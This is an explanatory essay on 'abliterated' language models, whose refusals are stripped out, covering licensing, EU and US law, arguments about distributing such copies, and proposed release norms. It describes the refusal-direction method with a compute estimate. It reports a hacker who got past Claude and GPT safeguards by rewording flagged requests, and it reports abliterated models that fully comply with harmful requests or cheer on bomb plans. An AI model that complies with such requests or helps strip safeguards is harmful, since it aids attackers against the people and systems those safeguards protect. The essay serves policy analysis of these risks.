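All the original pages in LibreAGI's catalogue were still on Hugging Face a day later, so the archive was still only a precaution. It was tiny compared with the thousands of altered models there. If Hugging Face removed those models, most users would have to search harder for a copy, but determined ones would probably find one. Removing models without notice would leave less time to copy them, but it would give legitimate users no chance to object.

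### Licence terms on altered copies

Many developers attach an acceptable use policy to their models. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) describes these policies as lists of content users may not generate and purposes for which they may not use the model. Such a policy can still apply to an altered copy of the weights, even after the refusals that supported it have been removed.

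Licences differ on whether people may alter a model in these ways. Apache 2.0, a common permissive licence, lets anyone modify and republish a model if they pass on the licence and mark the files they changed. It doesn't require them to preserve the model's refusals. Meta's acceptable use policy for Llama 3.3 forbids intentionally circumventing or removing safety measures. Taken literally, that prohibits abliterating the model to translate for a court as well as to write malware.

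Enforcement depends on the developer, which can send Hugging Face a takedown notice if it believes a copy infringes its intellectual property. If the uploader files a valid counter-notification, the developer has 14 US business days to take legal action. It would have to repeat this for every copy, often against people who use pseudonyms, and it would gain little from winning.

Licence terms also get lost as people copy files. The LibreAGI catalogue lists four compressed versions of a Qwen model under Apache 2.0, although their original pages state that the base model's licence applies. Someone who relied on the catalogue could break licence conditions without knowing they existed.

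### Whether the law covers the person who posts the model

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, normally the company that developed it and put it on the EU market. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* explains that uploading the model to another site doesn't avoid these duties. A hobbyist who posts an abliterated model on Hugging Face could therefore be a provider in principle, if the edit created a new model.

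Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, a person who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning the risk of large-scale harm from the most powerful models. The Commission will generally presume such a difference when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. In its *General FAQ*, the Commission expects this only in "exceptional circumstances".

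People who alter a model often can't find out how much computing power its developer used. The *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives substitute thresholds for such cases: a third of 10²³ operations for most general-purpose models and a third of 10²⁵ for models with systemic risk.

Abliteration needs far less. Suppose someone looks for the refusal direction in a model with 70 billion weights by running 1,000 prompts of 100 tokens each. Processing a token takes about two operations per weight, so the total is roughly

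2 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1,000 × 100) = 1.4 × 10¹⁶ operations

Even the lower threshold, about 3.3 × 10²², is more than two million times as high, so someone who repeated the search 1,000 times with different settings would still be well below the threshold.

A regulator could also argue that removing refusal from a very capable model is a significant change, even though it takes almost no computation. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) describes the computing threshold as a presumption and the underlying test as a case-by-case judgement. Mondaq's *New era of compliance in the EU* includes the possibility of removing safeguards among the factors that affect a model's systemic risk. The Commission's FAQ makes this reading of the rules less likely because it mentions only the computing threshold. No regulator is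 publicly known to have used the argument against the publisher of an abliterated model.

A publisher whose modification crosses the threshold may still have only light duties. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) explains that the publisher would have to meet a provider's ordinary obligations only for the modification itself. In practice, the Act deals with abliteration mainly through the original developer. If a model has systemic risk, its developer has to take into account that others may strip its safeguards.

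State laws in the US also focus on large developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has the same revenue threshold for its main duties. A person who edits a downloaded model at home falls far below these thresholds.

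So none of these three laws appears to require an ordinary publisher of an abliterated model to test it, label it or report misuse, but criminal law still applies. ConductAtlas links Hugging Face's rule on malicious code to the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the UK's Computer Misuse Act. The British act makes it an offence to supply a program believing someone is likely to use it for hacking. Advertising a model for breaking into systems is legally riskier than publishing the same weights for research, so a court, as well as a moderator, may consider how the publisher describes the model.

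### The case for letting users decide

Weidmann, Heretic's developer, told Stokel-Walker that removing refusal "turns a model into an answering machine" and does nothing more. On this view, the person who acts on an answer is responsible for the consequences, just as with a search engine. Fafuła's results contradict the claim that nothing else changes, but they don't affect the argument about responsibility or Weidmann's fear that, under restrictions, only the powerful would have unrestricted models.

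Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 to investigate its own break-in supports the practical side of this argument. Boudier (2026), in *Be Ready Before the Attack*, explains that forensic work means submitting large amounts of real attack data, which commercial models' guardrails tend to block. OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* presents this as a lesson about control, since people who own a local copy of a model don't depend on a hosting provider to decide what it will do.

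However, neither account mentions an abliterated copy of GLM-5.2. The episode is therefore a strong argument for open weights but a weaker one for altered copies, which defenders need only when the original model refuses their work. The start-up Abliteration, whose co-founder Devon makes money from demand for altered copies, argues that this happens often. Devon wants defenders to "move as fast as possible" by reproducing what an attacker would do, according to SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*.

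Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, doubts that guardrails can separate attackers from defenders. Uren describes a hacker with little skill who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies while claiming to be doing authorised security tests. In more than 1,000 sessions, Opus flagged nine violations of its usage policy and GPT-5.2 flagged one, and each time the hacker only had to reword the request. Uren calls the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and wants governments to focus on strengthening computer systems instead.

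Removing safeguards adds little danger if they barely slow an attacker down. But the case involved models from late 2025, and safeguards vary, as Anthropic's later comparison of GLM-5.3 with protected Claude models showed. A company that runs its own model can also close an attacker's account when it discovers misuse.

Access to finished copies has also helped research. Fafuła found greater optimism in abliterated models he had downloaded, and Abliterlitics could compare versions of Gemma only because their publishers had posted them. If hosts removed such files, researchers could make their own, but they would learn less about the models other people use.

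### The case against mass distribution

Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove a model's safeguards themselves, but he considers it a different matter to offer everyone unrestricted access to models with the safeguards already removed. He described Hugging Face's collection to Stokel-Walker as "a natural magnet for the bad guys" and suggested someone should talk to the company about it.

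This argument doesn't depend on keeping the method secret, because a popular site also reaches people who would never learn to edit a model. George Kurtz, chief executive of CrowdStrike, also told Stokel-Walker that abliterated models were "certainly problematic". CrowdStrike sells protection against cyberattacks, so he has a commercial interest in the subject.

Samuel Hunter of the US research consortium NCITE is more concerned about the encouragement abliterated models give than the information. He told NPR that some respond to a plan to build a bomb with cheerful enthusiasm, which might push an isolated person further. A search engine doesn't do that, so Weidmann's comparison leaves out part of the risk. NCITE demonstrated abliterated models to members of the US House of Representatives in April 2026, and Representative Andy Ogles said afterwards that their ready availability was frightening.

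This position is weakened by a lack of documented cases in which harm depended on a published copy. Its advocates can answer that waiting for such cases becomes more dangerous as models become more capable. Stokel-Walker reports that Anthropic's researchers removed GLM-5.3's safety restrictions and found that the model then complied with every harmful request in one set of tests. Fasano and colleagues judge that the model's weak safeguards significantly increase what malicious actors can do.

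### Release with conditions

Anthropic says it has never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and that all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should go through mandatory safety testing. It published this position after many large technology companies backed an open letter against banning open weights. In *Anthropic posted cringe on main*, Iaso (2026) replies that Anthropic is advocating what amounts to a ban.

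Whether that is fair depends on how evaluators test the model. If they test an open model only as its developer released it, strong refusals could be enough to pass, but abliteration would make the result meaningless within days. If they remove the refusals first, refusal training can't help, and a very capable model may be able to pass only by lacking dangerous knowledge. The second test is more realistic, but it might effectively ban the most capable models.

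The International AI Safety Report, as NPR summarises it, suggests that developers evaluate a model's potential for harm before releasing it, and that hosting sites limit access to models trained specifically for harmful purposes. The report acknowledges that features useful in medicine or research can also help someone do harm, and that it can be hard to tell helpful uses from harmful ones once the weights are public.

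Andrew Arditi, whose research led to abliteration, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn". A person can consistently support publishing his paper in 2024, when models were less dangerous, and still object to releasing a ready-made abliterated copy of GLM-5.3.

The three positions are partly about different actions. Weidmann's argument is strongest for people who alter and run a model themselves, and Woodward's is strongest against a large company distributing finished copies to everyone. A host could accept both by leaving research papers and editing tools alone while restricting altered copies of the most capable models. A tool like Heretic, which needs only two lines of instructions, already removes much of the difficulty of editing, at least with small models. That weakens an objection Weidmann could make, that freedom to edit means little to people who lack the skill or the hardware.

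### Norms for each form of access

The table lists nine norms that could govern the release of altered models. "Practised" means someone has followed the norm, "proposed" means someone has recommended it, and "inferred" means it follows from the cases but has no known advocate. The entries on what each norm could have prevented are all inferences.

| Norm | Where it fits | Basis | What it could have prevented | Cost or limit |
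|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible label | Hosted demos, steering tools, published weights | Practised by Anthropic and Neuronpedia | People downloading PoisonGPT without learning about its false fact | Participants in a blinded trial would know their group |
| Time limit | Hosted demos, trials | Practised by Anthropic (one day) and Kirk and colleagues (four weeks) | Attachment that grows with months of use | Nobody can repeat the work after closure |
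| Filters left in place | Hosted demos, steering tools, paid services | Practised by Goodfire | Dangerous replies to casual visitors | Blocks some research; people who run the weights can leave filters out |
| Distinct name and lineage | Published weights | Inferred; one Gemma publisher credited its source | Researchers testing identical weights as if they were two models | Others can delete the information |
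| Before-and-after tests | All forms | Proposed by Anthropic for steered models; practised by Abliterlitics | Many people choosing a badly damaged copy of Gemma | Computing time; tests miss changes nobody thought of |
| Informed consent | Trials; inferred for companions in daily use | Practised by Kirk and colleagues | Users of a warm model not knowing how it might affect them | Slow, and impractical for anonymous downloads |
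| A way to report faults | All forms | Practised by Kirk and colleagues, and by Anthropic for Fable 5 | Reports of unplanned faults in Jane Street's models going unchecked | Staff must compare each report with the original model |
| Plan for withdrawal | Hosted forms; for weights, a delay before release | Practised by Anthropic and, as a delay, by Z.ai | Faulty files staying in use after someone finds the fault | Has little effect once people have copied the weights |
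| Published account of results | Demos, contests, vetted access | Practised by Kirk and colleagues, and partly by Jane Street | Losing most of what Golden Gate Claude's users discovered | Takes work and must protect users' privacy |

Some of these norms conflict. A label would spoil a blinded trial, so researchers have to rely on general consent beforehand and a debriefing afterwards. A time limit protects users but makes the findings harder to check, as happened when Goodfire closed Ember. An operator can reduce this problem by keeping a version available to researchers after closing the chat service.

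### What a download page could contain

Most of the useful norms for published weights concern what information to include on the download page. A publisher could name the original model and its exact version, the editing method, any further training, the compression and the conversation template. Each of these details would have helped someone. Fafuła, for example, lost a full set of results because of an outdated template.

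The page could also give the file's cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, so people could recognise a renamed model. The forum post on LibreAGI reports that every file in the archive's 33 entries matched the size and hash of the original on Hugging Face, and that the catalogue's digital signature was valid. However, the key for checking the signature comes from the same website as the catalogue. Anyone who took over the site could replace both, so the signature protects only people who saved the key earlier. Compressing a model changes its hash, so a compressed copy would need its own hash and a link to the version it came from.

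Before-and-after tests take more work than writing a description, but publishers don't need a large laboratory to run them. *What does abliteration actually cost* compares one of huihui-ai's models, chosen because many people were already using it, with the original. The publisher could have run the same kind of comparison before uploading the file. Such a comparison should include some tasks that the original model never refuses.

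The number of questions matters. If a model answers 85% of questions correctly, the standard error on 100 questions is

√(0.85 × 0.15 / 100) ≈ 0.036

or 3.6 percentage points. For the difference between two models tested on separate sets of questions, it is about 5 points, so a drop of 5 points could easily be chance. With 1,000 questions it falls to about 1.6 points. Giving both models the same questions usually reduces it further, and costs nothing extra.

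Small publishers may not bother to report lineage and test results, but a few accounts supply most downloads of uncensored models. A host could therefore require the reports only from accounts above a certain number of downloads, and cover most downloads by checking a few dozen publishers. No source proposes this rule. It would give users better information, but it wouldn't stop anyone who wants a model that answers harmful requests, and high compliance scores might even attract such people. To avoid that, a host could collect those scores privately and publish only the results on ordinary tasks.

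### Withdrawing or restricting a file

Hugging Face lets publishers require contact details before a download, so a publisher who can't recall a file could still warn the people who downloaded it about a faulty template or a damaged model. This suggestion is an inference from the cases. People with sensitive but lawful uses may not want to share their details, and the warning wouldn't reach anyone who got a copy elsewhere.

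The same kind of gate does little to prevent misuse when the publisher decides who gets access. The abliterated GLM-5.3 that stayed on Hugging Face after October had one, but someone who has removed a model's refusals has little reason to turn users away. For the most capable models, the host or an independent body would have to make that decision.

Hugging Face could base such a restriction on public evaluations of the original model, like CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3, instead of testing each altered copy. A small Gemma model for home computers could then stay open to everyone, while altered copies of GLM-5.3 would require a check of identity and purpose. This is also an inference, and it has a gap, because the original GLM-5.3 has weak safeguards and is available without such a check. The restriction would mainly affect people who want a ready-made copy and aren't willing to get around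 the refusals themselves, the group Woodward worries about.
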